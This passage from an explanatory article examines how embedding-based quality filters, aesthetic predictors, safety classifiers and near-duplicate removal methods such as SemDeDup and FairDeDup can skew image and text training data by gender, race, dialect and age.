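The developer freezes the encoder, so that nothing inside it changes any more, and collects ratings for a sample of examples. The encoder turns each rated example into an embedding x. Training then finds a list of weights w, one for each number in the embedding, and a constant b, such that

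score(x) = w · x + b

comes as close as possible to the ratings. The developer scores the whole pool this way and keeps the examples above a threshold. Scoring costs little more than embedding, so the method works for billions of examples that nobody could rate by hand.

Text filters often replace the ratings with a reference set, a collection of documents that the developer trusts. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual recipe. They embed equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the pool as lists of 384 numbers, train a logistic regression to tell the two apart, and keep the pool documents that look most like reference documents. Logistic regression puts the score above through a curve that turns it into a probability. If the classifier were perfect, that probability would be

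s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_pool(x))

where p_ref and p_pool are how common documents like x are in the reference set and in the pool. Suppose that texts in some dialect make up 1% of the pool but 0.1% of the reference set, and that the classifier can detect nothing about them except the dialect. They all score about 0.09, while a kind of text that is equally common in both collections scores 0.5. The dialect would lose out even with a faultless encoder, because the developer chose a reference set that contains little of it.

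### Ratings, encoder or pool

For a linear score, the average gap between two groups has a simple form:

average score of A − average score of B = w · (average embedding of A − average embedding of B)

The classifier learns its weights from the ratings. The difference between the groups' average embeddings depends on the encoder and on what the groups' examples contain. Both determine the gap in average scores, so an encoder that separates men from women creates no gap if the classifier gives that direction zero weight.

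A gap between two groups' average scores can come from the raters' preferences or from differences in the pool, and an audit of the scores alone can't distinguish between them. In a simplified example, embeddings have just two entries, one for sharpness and one for gender, and pictures of men average (0.5, −0.2) while pictures of women average (0.5, 0.2). If the raters cared only about sharpness, the classifier's weights might be (2, 0), and the gap would be zero. If they also slightly preferred pictures of women, the weights might be (2, 0.5), and women would score 0.2 higher on average. But women would also score 0.2 higher with weights of (2, 0) if their pictures in the pool were sharper, averaging (0.6, 0.2).

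A developer can test whether a bias in the scores comes from the ratings or the encoder by changing one at a time: retraining the scoring layer on other people's ratings while keeping the encoder, or keeping the ratings and swapping the encoder. To rule out differences in the pool, the developer can score pairs of examples that differ only in the group they represent, as in the experiment with computer-generated faces described earlier.

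Nait Saada and colleagues ran a test of this kind for document length rather than for a group of people. Their classifier gave higher scores to shorter documents when the reference set was OpenOrca, a set of instructions and answers. It showed no such preference when they used KnowledgePile as the reference set and kept the same encoder and pool. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than those in the pool, and the preference disappeared when the researchers used shorter pool documents to train the classifier, so the reference set had caused it. The same procedure would work for testing whether a classifier prefers a dialect.

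### Which pictures count as attractive

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a small network that takes an image's CLIP embedding and predicts how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. The non-profit LAION ran it on its LAION-5B dataset and extracted about 1.2 billion English-captioned images that scored at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on this selection. A stricter selection with a threshold of 6.5 has about 625,000 images and is popular for fine-tuning.

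Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, compared the captions in the two versions. For each identity term, they calculated the pointwise mutual information, which here is the logarithm of the ratio of the term's pass rate to the overall pass rate. A positive value means captions with the term pass more often than average, and a negative value means less often.

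Captions mentioning women passed most often of all the terms, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often than average. Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians passed more often than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. The strict version has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", but only 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender" and none with "non-binary".

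Only about one in 1,900 images in the looser version passes the stricter version's threshold, so even a small difference in average scores could produce these gaps. The looser version had already been through the CLIP similarity filter and the 4.5 threshold, so the comparison does not measure the effects of those steps.

A group doesn't necessarily benefit from being selected more often. Taylor and colleagues connect the result to the "male gaze", the tradition in Western art of painting women to please a male viewer. If they are right, the bias is in how the selected pictures show women, which counting captions can't measure. Their reading is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the pictures of women that pass with those that fail.

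They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached even 6. This looks like strong evidence against non-Western art until one compares the other departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21%) |
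| Asian art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4%) |
| European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) |
| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) |
| Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) |

European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median as the department with no passes. If that department had the same pass rate, about two of its 6,191 images would be expected to reach 6, and there would be about a one in seven chance that none did. Greek and Roman art scores lower still. The predictor seems to favour flat, realistic pictures over photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from. Taylor and colleagues also raise this explanation, and their results for WikiArt, a collection of mostly Western paintings, support it. In that collection, 40% of portraits reached 6, but none of the 4,968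 abstract paintings did. All 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, scored at least 6, compared with 65 of Picasso's 762.

A preference for flat, realistic pictures still affects cultures unequally. If a culture's art in the pool consists mainly of masks, textiles and carvings, selection will remove nearly all of it, and a generator trained on the remaining data will have few examples of that art to learn from. But the remedy would be to stop penalising objects, and an encoder that represented African art better might not help.

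### Who rated the pictures

To find out where these preferences might have come from, Taylor and colleagues searched code repositories, blog posts, a chat server and an unlisted video for traces of how the predictor was made. Its ratings came from three datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photo contest website, 2002–2012 | 210 |
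| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from LAION-5B | 18 volunteers | 1.5 |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures. According to that dataset's documentation, its raters were mostly Western and educated, and tended to prefer fantasy and science. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone and chose the network and the mix of datasets based on which results he liked best.

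The contest ratings also had a different meaning from the others, because members scored a photograph against a theme such as skylines, while the volunteers scored each picture on its own. The predictor learned only the average rating, although AVA's developers had found that contest members disagreed more about unconventional photographs. Averaging can remove pictures that a minority of raters love, even if the encoder contributes no bias. If half of the raters give a picture 9 and the other half give it 3, the average is 6 and the picture misses a threshold of 6.5, while a competent picture that everyone rates 7 passes.

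The ratings are a likely cause of the preference for realism, since 60% of the rated images are photographs. The cause of the gender skew is still unclear, because Taylor and colleagues didn't retrain the predictor with other raters or another encoder. A simpler check would be to measure how much higher contest members rated AVA's photographs of women than its photographs of men, and compare that gap with the predictor's. If the two gaps are about the same, the skew comes from the ratings. If the predictor's gap is much wider, the encoder or the scoring layer has added to it.

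### Text filters that count words

Early quality filters for text used no encoder. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a logistic regression on counts of words and short word sequences to distinguish ordinary web pages from Wikipedia, books and web pages linked in popular Reddit posts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools, and from urban areas with more expensive houses and more educated adults, tended to score higher.

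The filter's scores depended partly on features that had little to do with the quality of the writing. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, other things being equal. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. The classifier trained on OpenOrca had favoured shorter documents, so whether longer documents score higher or lower can depend on the reference set. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the scores didn't correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary awards.

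In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis from schools to 10.3 million websites, using the pages on which the owners describe themselves. They tested ten filters. Four of the quality classifiers used the same low-quality training examples and differed only in their reference texts, so differences in their results must come from the choice of reference. The classifiers partly filtered by topic and removed pages by people in different occupations at different rates.

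Simple rules also removed pages unevenly. A set of limits on length, repetition and symbols removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages but only 16% of counsellors' pages. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. The gap between occupations may be due to shop pages with many product names and little prose, which is a difference in the pool. Lucy and colleagues note that filters in general tend to remove pages built around images.

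So when a newer filter that does use embeddings turns out to have a social skew, the embeddings are only one suspect.

### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, and it has its own consistent grammar. In "he be driving", for example, "be" shows that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how 16 automated filters treat this variety and White Mainstream English, which is associated with white Americans and common on Wikipedia. They used a dialect detector to collect equal numbers of web documents in each variety and compared the average scores. Thirteen filters were more likely to remove documents in African American Language.

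Most of these filters don't use a pretrained encoder:

| What the score is based on | Filters tested |
|---|---|
| Words and short word sequences | 10: one for language, one for toxicity and eight for quality |
| Embeddings from a pretrained neural encoder | 1: the FineWeb-Edu classifier |
| A large language model's judgement | 5: AskLLM and the four criteria of QuRating |

Nine of the ten word-based filters use fastText, which learns a vector for each word during training and averages the vectors, and the tenth uses word-sequence probabilities. The result for the 16 filters is therefore mainly evidence about words and reference sets. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers with Wikipedia as the reference set, even though Wikipedia contains very little African American Language. The African American Language documents were also about a third shorter on average, which could have affected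 their scores.

The evidence about embeddings comes from comparing FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with FineWeb-Edu, the part of it that a classifier judged educational. The classifier's developers had the language model Llama 3 rate sample pages for educational value, then trained a scoring layer to predict those ratings from embeddings produced by the encoder Snowflake Arctic Embed. The dialect detector identified African American Language in 0.03% of FineWeb documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, about one thirtieth of the original share.

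However, the detector is unreliable. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers check a sample of its hits in C4. The speakers found features of African American Language in only 23.0% to 44.7% of the texts, depending on the detector's confidence, and the most confident hits were wrong most often. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A filter for educational pages should remove those, so part of the fall probably comes from removing spam.

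Unreliable labels probably can't explain the whole difference. If only 23% of the hits in FineWeb are genuine and every hit in FineWeb-Edu is, the true share would still have fallen more than sevenfold, from about 0.007% to 0.0009%. This estimate assumes that the detector is no worse on FineWeb than on C4, and that it misses genuine texts at the same rate in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu.

The classifier's scores may reflect what the documents say rather than their dialect. About 12% of the African American Language documents in C4 overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics, and song lyrics are rarely educational in any variety of English. In that case, the difference in scores would come from Llama 3's ratings and the contents of the pool. To separate these explanations, researchers could write the same lesson in both varieties and have Llama 3 and the classifier each score both versions. If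 Llama 3 rated them equally and the classifier didn't, the encoder or the scoring layer would be causing the difference.

Keeping more of these documents would not necessarily represent speakers of African American Language better. The annotators found features of the dialect in some C4 texts, but judged 51% of those texts unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

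Nor do trained classifiers always skew more than the rules they replace. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared two word lists with two classifiers on sentences from web pages. These are the shares of sentences that three of the filters flagged for removal:

| Sentences that mention | C4's list of forbidden words | Dolma's fastText classifier | HateBERT, a neural network |
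|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% |

The word list had by far the largest gaps. But Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they aren't rates for web text in general. A group whose sentences often contain forbidden words will contribute many sentences that the other filters had no reason to flag. HateBERT also flagged too few sentences for a useful comparison.

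### A taste for Wikipedia

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They used a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia articles, trying to keep their content the same. They then scored both versions with three educational classifiers, including the one behind FineWeb-Edu.

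All three classifiers gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and by slightly more than 0.4 for the other two. After rewriting, 5% to 7% of the documents that had scored 2 or less reached 3, a common threshold for keeping a page. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested, so the increase wasn't limited to one topic.

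They didn't compare groups of writers. But if a classifier rewards the style of an encyclopedia, it will give lower scores to people who explain the same facts more conversationally, and it seems likely that a preference for one style could favor some social groups over others in this way. School newspaper articles with "I" and "you" had also scored lower.

The three classifiers share an encoder but learned from different language models' ratings, so the preference could come from the encoder or from a bias common to the language models' ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 documents using the language model's instructions. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's, and they concluded that much of the problem starts with the model's ratings.

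This evidence is weaker than it seems. If the language model rated every document higher than the students did by the same amount, the documents' order would stay the same, and a developer could undo the effect by raising the threshold. Testing whether the model favors Wikipedia-style text more than the students do would require both to rate the original and rewritten versions. The 100 documents were also those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so they aren't typical of the web.

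### The filter behind DALL·E 2

The clearest evidence that a classifier's skew can reach the next model comes from DALL·E 2, the image generator OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data so that the model wouldn't produce explicit pictures. It began with a few hundred positive and negative examples of each category, then repeatedly had people label images that were difficult for the classifiers. It set the thresholds to catch nearly everything harmful, accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break any rule.

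OpenAI has not disclosed which network these classifiers were built on. It said only that it reused its approach from GLIDE, an earlier image generator. For GLIDE, it fitted a small classifier to CLIP embeddings, so the DALL·E 2 filter probably worked similarly.

To test the filter, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full data produced more men than women, while the model trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI then found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

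In this case, selection amplified the bias and the trained model then visibly changed, which few other studies have shown together. The comparison didn't include a random subset of equal size, but if the test filter removed as little as 5% of the images, having less data is unlikely to explain the difference.

The size of the effect is puzzling. If "man" and "woman" had been equally common before filtering, reductions of 6% and 14% would lower the share of "woman" from 50% to 47.8%. A shift of about two points can't by itself turn a mostly male set of executives into an almost entirely male one. The filter may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women in business settings than of women in general, or training may have exaggerated a modest skew. OpenAI gave no counts for the "ceo" pictures, so the change may also have been smaller than it looks.

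OpenAI suggested two reasons for the uneven removal. The pool may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even an accurate filter would remove more pictures of them. Or the classifiers may have been biased by how they were built or how the categories were defined. People could find out by checking a sample of the removed pictures. If the filter had wrongly removed harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men, the classifier or its labels would be at fault. OpenAI reported no such check.

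### Repairing the skew

Even without knowing the cause, OpenAI could correct much of the result. It trained another small classifier, a linear layer on top of a small CLIP model, to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image that had survived the filter then got the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

and counted that much in training. Suppose that a kind of picture is twice as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data. The classifier, having seen equal numbers from both, gives such a picture a probability of 2/3 of being unfiltered. The weight is 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2, which restores the original balance.

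OpenAI kept this classifier weak because a powerful one might learn the filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. After reweighting, the words "man" and "woman" were each within 1% of their original frequency. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its pictures for the prompts that had shown bias came much closer to those of the unfiltered model.

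So a scoring layer on CLIP embeddings can reduce a skew as well as introduce one. But reweighting only makes the surviving pictures count for more, and can't restore the variety of those the filter removed. It can only correct differences that the embedding captures. It is also designed to match the unfiltered data, and the model trained on that data already generated more male than female executives.

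According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened the broad filters for sexual and violent images in this version and added narrower ones for particularly harmful kinds, such as graphic sexual imagery. This left more training data and, OpenAI wrote, reduced the bias against generating women. OpenAI again named both the pool and the classifier as possible causes of the bias, and published no figures for the improvement. By default, DALL·E 3 showed people who were disproportionately white, young and female. The gender skew had evidently reversed, but the looser filter may not be the reason, because much else about the model had also changed.

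The DALL·E 3 system card has some evidence that better labels can improve a classifier considerably without a better encoder. To screen the pictures that DALL·E 3 generates, rather than its training data, OpenAI trained a small model on a frozen CLIP encoder. It first labelled a picture as sexual if the prompt had been unsafe, but these labels were often wrong. On pictures from early users, the model trained on them scored a sexual picture above a harmless one 73.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting the labels with the help of another company's image classifier raised this to 81.1%. OpenAI didn't report the results separately for pictures of men and women, so they don't show whether the corrected labels also made the errors more equal.

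## Removing near-duplicates in embedding space

Web image collections contain many duplicates, often because different shops display the same product photo. A model learns little from another copy, so developers remove duplicates before training. They can find identical files by comparing them directly, but they often use embeddings to find near-duplicates.

Whether this kind of selection keeps an example depends on the other examples in the pool, not on captions, ratings or reference sets. If the selected data are skewed, the likely causes are therefore the encoder, the threshold and the images.

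### How SemDeDup works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, were looking for semantic duplicates: pictures that differ in their crop, margins or colours but show the same thing, usually because they come from the same original. They distinguish these from pictures that are merely redundant, such as photographs of two golden retrievers in two parks. Their method has four steps:

1. Embed every image with CLIP, ignoring its caption.
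2. Sort the embeddings into 50,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of 50,000 centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair within a cluster, and treat pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. From each set of duplicates, keep the image least similar to the cluster's centre and drop the rest.

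The clusters serve only to save time. Comparing every pair in a dataset of 440 million images would take about 190 quadrillion comparisons, and comparing images only within the same cluster reduces that number by a factor of tens of thousands.

Abbas and colleagues chose the threshold by deciding how much data they wanted to keep. For LAION-440M, a filtered part of LAION-2B, the relationship was:

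| Similarity that counts as a duplicate | Share of images left |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 80% |
| 0.97 | 72% |
| 0.93 | 63% |
| 0.876 | 50% |
| 0.74 | 20% |

At the strictest thresholds, the method removes mostly copies. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. As the threshold falls, more of the matched pairs are different pictures of similar things. Halving the dataset requires a threshold of 0.876, at which the method probably treats some photographs of different people as duplicates.

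CLIP is also not very good at recognising copies. *DataComp* (2023) compared CLIP with a model trained to detect copies, using both to search for copies of test images. With both set so that 90% of their matches were correct, the copy detector found 80% of the true copies and CLIP found 2%. A developer who wants CLIP to catch most copies must therefore accept many false matches.

These false matches do little harm to overall accuracy. A CLIP model trained on the deduplicated half of LAION-440M scored 68.3% on ImageNet, compared with 68.7% for one trained on the full dataset, while removing images at random lowered accuracy much more. The choice of which duplicate to keep also hardly mattered. With 40% of the data left, keeping a random image from each set gave the same ImageNet accuracy, 66.9%, as keeping the one farthest from the centre.

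The method is now in routine use. NVIDIA offers it in its data-curation software. The company also used a version of it to remove about 30% of the training videos for its video models, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025).

### How one threshold could treat groups differently

Suppose a pool has 100 pictures of group A and 100 of group B, and none is a copy of another. The encoder spreads A's pictures out, so the threshold sorts them into 60 sets, many with only one picture. It places B's pictures closer together, and they fall into 40 sets. One picture survives from each set, which turns an even split into 60/40. For each group,

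pass rate = 1 / (average number of pictures per set)

Group A averages 1.67 pictures per set, and 60% of its pictures pass, while group B averages 2.5 per set, and 40% pass. This would be amplification that the encoder causes at the selection stage.

An encoder that treats both groups alike could also produce these numbers. If B's 100 pictures were 40 photographs that websites had reposted, the pool would have overstated the amount of material about B, and the 60/40 split would correctly reflect the number of distinct photographs.

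Removing duplicates can also reduce a skew. If a pool has 150 pictures of men and 100 of women, but 50 of the pictures of men are copies, perfect deduplication leaves 100 of each. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) gives this as a reason to deduplicate, since duplicates can unbalance the data and bias the model. Auditors therefore need to know which of the removed pictures were true copies.

SemDeDup keeps the image in each set of duplicates that is farthest from the cluster's centre, which could work against the skew from uneven spacing. If most of the doctors in a cluster are men, its centre will lie closer to the men's pictures, so in a set with both men and women, a woman's picture is more likely to be kept. But this only helps if sets are mixed. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (2020) reports that commercial face-recognition systems gave higher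 similarity scores to pairs of people from the same demographic group than to pairs from different groups. If CLIP behaves similarly, most sets will contain only one group, and the choice of which image to keep will make little difference to the balance.

### How close together encoders place each group

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, measured how close together CLIP places images of faces from the same demographic group. They embedded 86,744 pictures from FairFace, a dataset of faces labeled by perceived race, gender and age. After evening out the group sizes, they averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs within each group.

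| Group | Average similarity within the group |
|---|---|
| Men | 0.566 |
| Women | 0.592 |
| White | 0.573 |
| Latino or Hispanic | 0.589 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.594 |
| Black | 0.604 |
| East Asian, Southeast Asian | 0.623 |
| Indian | 0.626 |
| Aged 0–2 | 0.692 |
| Aged 20–59 (four age ranges) | 0.573–0.575 |
| Aged over 70 | 0.623 |

Combining the categories widens the gaps. Among people over 70, the average was 0.613 for White men and 0.712 for Black women. If similarity within a group determined the pass rate, SemDeDup would remove children most heavily, and women more heavily than men.

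However, these averages are far below 0.876. SemDeDup acts only on the most similar pairs, and we can infer little about them from an average. But a small gap between averages can have a large effect, as it can with a strict cutoff on scores. If the similarities followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.08 (an invented figure), about 5 in 100,000 pairs of men and 19 in 100,000 pairs of women would exceed 0.876. Real similarities may not follow such curves, though, and FairFace contains cropped faces, whereas in an ordinary web picture the clothes and background also affect the embedding, perhaps more than the face does.

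Face-recognition research has found similar differences with other encoders. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports that two different women tended to score as more alike than two different men among Caucasian, African American and Asian faces. The model in *Towards Fair Face Verification* was trained on about 1.3 million pictures, split roughly equally among four ranges of skin tone. Its average similarity still ranged from 0.002 for Caucasian faces to 0.009 for Asian, 0.020 for African and 0.032 for Indian faces, so balancing the training data by skin tone evidently didn't make the spacing equal. These values are all close to zero, though, because face-recognition models, unlike CLIP, are trained to separate different people.

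The photographs may be partly responsible, and a better encoder can't recover detail missing from them. According to *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022), two different people look more alike to a face-recognition system when both pictures are too dark or both are too bright, because the pictures hold less detail. In the paper's identity-style photographs, African Americans were more often underexposed and Caucasians more often overexposed.

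No one appears to have tested directly whether uneven spacing makes SemDeDup remove more examples from one group. Wolfe and Caliskan measured the spacing but did not remove duplicates. The main study of SemDeDup's effect on groups removed duplicates but did not measure the spacing.

### Which pictures SemDeDup removed

That study is by Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, who also proposed a modified version of SemDeDup with the same name as the paper. To see who disappears, they ran both methods on pictures from FACET, a dataset in which reviewers labelled people's occupation or activity, apparent gender, skin tone and age. They repeated the test ten times with different random starts for the clustering, and calculated the share of pictures outside the largest category:

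| Share of pictures | Before | After SemDeDup | After FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender: not labelled masculine | 32.92% | 31.91% | 32.29% |
| Skin tone: darker or other | 51.28% | 50.46% | 51.06% |
| Age: younger, older or other | 44.74% | 43.62% | 44.06% |

All three shares fell slightly under SemDeDup, in the direction expected from Wolfe and Caliskan's measurements. The gender figures imply that the pass rate for pictures not labelled masculine was about 4.5% lower than for those labelled masculine, so if 50% of the masculine pictures passed, about 47.7% of the rest did. The relative gap under the CLIP filter in CommonPool was about three times as large.

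The shift could be larger or smaller on LAION. FACET presumably has few of the reposted copies common in web data, so most of the images SemDeDup removed from it may have been distinct pictures. In LAION, removing true copies might add to the shift or cancel it, depending on whose pictures people repost.

### Three CLIP models

Slyman and colleagues then trained three CLIP models: one on LAION-400M, one on the half that SemDeDup kept, and one on the half that FairDeDup kept. Broken links had reduced the full dataset to 375 million pairs. Both methods used an OpenAI CLIP model, 50,000 clusters, and a threshold that removed half of the data. General performance barely changed. Top-five accuracy on ImageNet was 89.9% for the full-data model and 89.7% for the other two.

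For the first fairness test, they asked each model to pick the right label for a person in FACET from 52 options such as doctor or dancer. For each label, they computed a disparity:

disparity = recall for one group − recall for the other

Recall is the share of people with a given label whom the model labels correctly. If a model recognises 80% of the masculine-looking doctors and 70% of the feminine-looking ones, the disparity is 0.10. The table gives the average absolute disparity across labels and the largest for any one label, and lower values are better.

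| Groups compared | Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine | Average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| | Worst | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Lighter and darker skin | Average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| | Worst | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger | Average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| | Worst | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
| Middle-aged and older | Average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
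| | Worst | 0.252 | 0.248 | 0.153 |

With SemDeDup, both gender figures rose. For skin tone, the average rose while the worst case improved, and all four age figures fell slightly.

The second test used FairFace and measured whom a model retrieves. Slyman and colleagues gave each model 240 captions with no mention of race, gender or age, such as "A photo of a smart person", and took the 1,000 faces closest to each caption. For each group, they computed

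skew = ln(group's share of the retrieved faces / group's share of the dataset)

A skew of 0 means that a group appears in proportion to its numbers. MaxSkew is the skew of the most overrepresented group, and MinSkew is the skew of the most underrepresented one. MinSkew is negative, but the table gives its absolute value, so lower is again better.

| | Measure | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
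| Gender | MinSkew | 0.159 | 0.223 | 0.182 |
| | MaxSkew | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| Race | MinSkew | 0.545 | 0.583 | 0.513 |
| | MaxSkew | 0.432 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Age | MinSkew | 0.618 | 0.702 | 0.647 |
| | MaxSkew | 0.241 | 0.224 | 0.296 |

The logarithms make the size of the changes hard to see. If the dataset were half men and half women, a gender MinSkew of 0.159 would mean that the less favoured gender made up about 43% of the retrieved faces, and 0.223 would mean about 40%. For race and age, SemDeDup made the most underrepresented group even more underrepresented, but it reduced the excess of the most overrepresented group.

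### How much of this SemDeDup caused

The gender result is the most consistent, since all four measures got worse with SemDeDup. But the changes are small and come from one model per dataset, so another training run could give somewhat different figures. The worst-case figures are especially uncertain because a label needed only 25 people in each group to count. In a group of 25, one more mistake changes recall by 0.04, which is almost as much as the 0.043 rise in the worst gender disparity.

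Slyman and colleagues also didn't train a model on a randomly chosen half of the data. They gave every model 16 passes over its data, so the SemDeDup model, with half as many examples, had about half as many training steps as the full-data model. Fewer examples or fewer steps could widen a gap between groups, whichever examples were removed. General accuracy stayed nearly the same, but that doesn't rule out a wider gap, because a model can lose accuracy on a small group without much effect on the average. Abbas and colleagues did train models on random subsets of LAION-440M, but used them to compare accuracy, not fairness.

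In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison with random removal, for face recognition. They removed 15.4% of a training set of 5.2 million faces as duplicates, and average accuracy rose from 97.20% to 97.27%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pictures of each person instead gave 97.18%. The small gain therefore came from removing duplicates, not from having fewer pictures. They found the duplicates with perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints of how an image looks, so the experiment doesn't test finding duplicates with embeddings.

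The "full" data had also already passed the CLIP filter, so the experiment can't show what deduplication would do to an unfiltered pool.

The age results also weaken uneven spacing as an explanation for the model's behaviour. CLIP places the youngest and oldest faces closest together, and in the labelled test SemDeDup lowered the share of younger and older people by slightly more than the other shares. Yet the age disparities on FACET shrank, although the age MinSkew on FairFace rose. These measures don't show which group did worse, so they can't confirm that the groups that lost pictures were also the ones the model treated less well.

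### Choosing a different survivor

FairDeDup relies on the finding that the choice of which duplicate to keep hardly affects accuracy. Slyman and colleagues listed 110 descriptions of people, such as "old black woman" and "person with light skin". They put each description into three simple captions and averaged the captions' embeddings into a prototype, a single embedding that represents the description.

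Within each cluster, FairDeDup tracks the average similarity between the pictures it has kept so far and each prototype. It takes an unprocessed picture and all the others within the similarity threshold of it. From this set, it keeps the picture closest to the prototype with the lowest average and drops the rest. For example, if the pictures kept from a cluster of doctors have an average similarity of 0.24 to "man" and 0.20 to "old woman", and no prototype has a lower average, FairDeDup next keeps the picture in the set whose CLIP embedding is closest to "old woman".

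Slyman and colleagues kept a separate tally for each cluster so that FairDeDup could not make up for a lack of women among doctors by keeping more women among nurses.

FairDeDup improved on SemDeDup in most comparisons, including every one for gender, skin tone and race. It also did better than the full data on some measures. For example, its worst disparity between middle-aged and older people was 0.153, compared with 0.252 for the full data. In the labelled test, it recovered nearly three quarters of the share that darker skin tones had lost, but only about two fifths of the losses for gender and age.

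One reason for this partial recovery may be that FairDeDup changes which picture is kept from each set of near-duplicates but still keeps only one. If an encoder places pictures of women close together, they form fewer sets, so fewer of them are kept. Choosing a different picture from a set that shows only women doesn't change this. Fixing it would require a stricter threshold for near-duplicates where pictures are closely packed, or keeping more than one picture per set.

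Clustering can cause a similar problem. Slyman and colleagues give the example of k-means splitting dancers into one cluster of men and one of women. FairDeDup processes the clusters separately, so it can't use one to balance the other.

The improvement did not extend to age. On FACET, the average disparity between middle-aged and younger people was 0.075 with FairDeDup, compared with 0.059 with SemDeDup and 0.063 with the full data. On FairFace, FairDeDup's age MaxSkew of 0.296 means that the most favoured age group appeared about 34% more often than it would have in proportion to its numbers, compared with 25% for SemDeDup.

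The list of descriptions may be the cause. More than half of the 110 describe young people, children or babies, and none specifically describes the middle-aged. The rule also compares raw similarities, which may be low because a description doesn't fit the cluster at all. In a cluster of doctors, the lowest average could well be for a description of a baby, and FairDeDup would then keep the image whose CLIP embedding is most similar to that description. Slyman and colleagues did not test other lists, so this explanation is speculative.

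FairDeDup uses one encoder both to find duplicates and to recognise groups. If CLIP fails to recognise some older women as old or as women, the correction will miss them. Slyman and colleagues acknowledge that the selection inherits the encoder's biases, and that the groups it uses reflect social convention more than how people identify themselves. Using a second encoder to recognise groups would at least make it less likely that both steps fail on the same pictures.

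### Later methods

No published study seems to have replicated the three-model comparison, and newer deduplication methods are mostly designed for other goals. *VL-Dedup* (2026), which scores pairs of captioned images, describes FairDeDup as earlier work but compares its own method with SemDeDup and three others instead.

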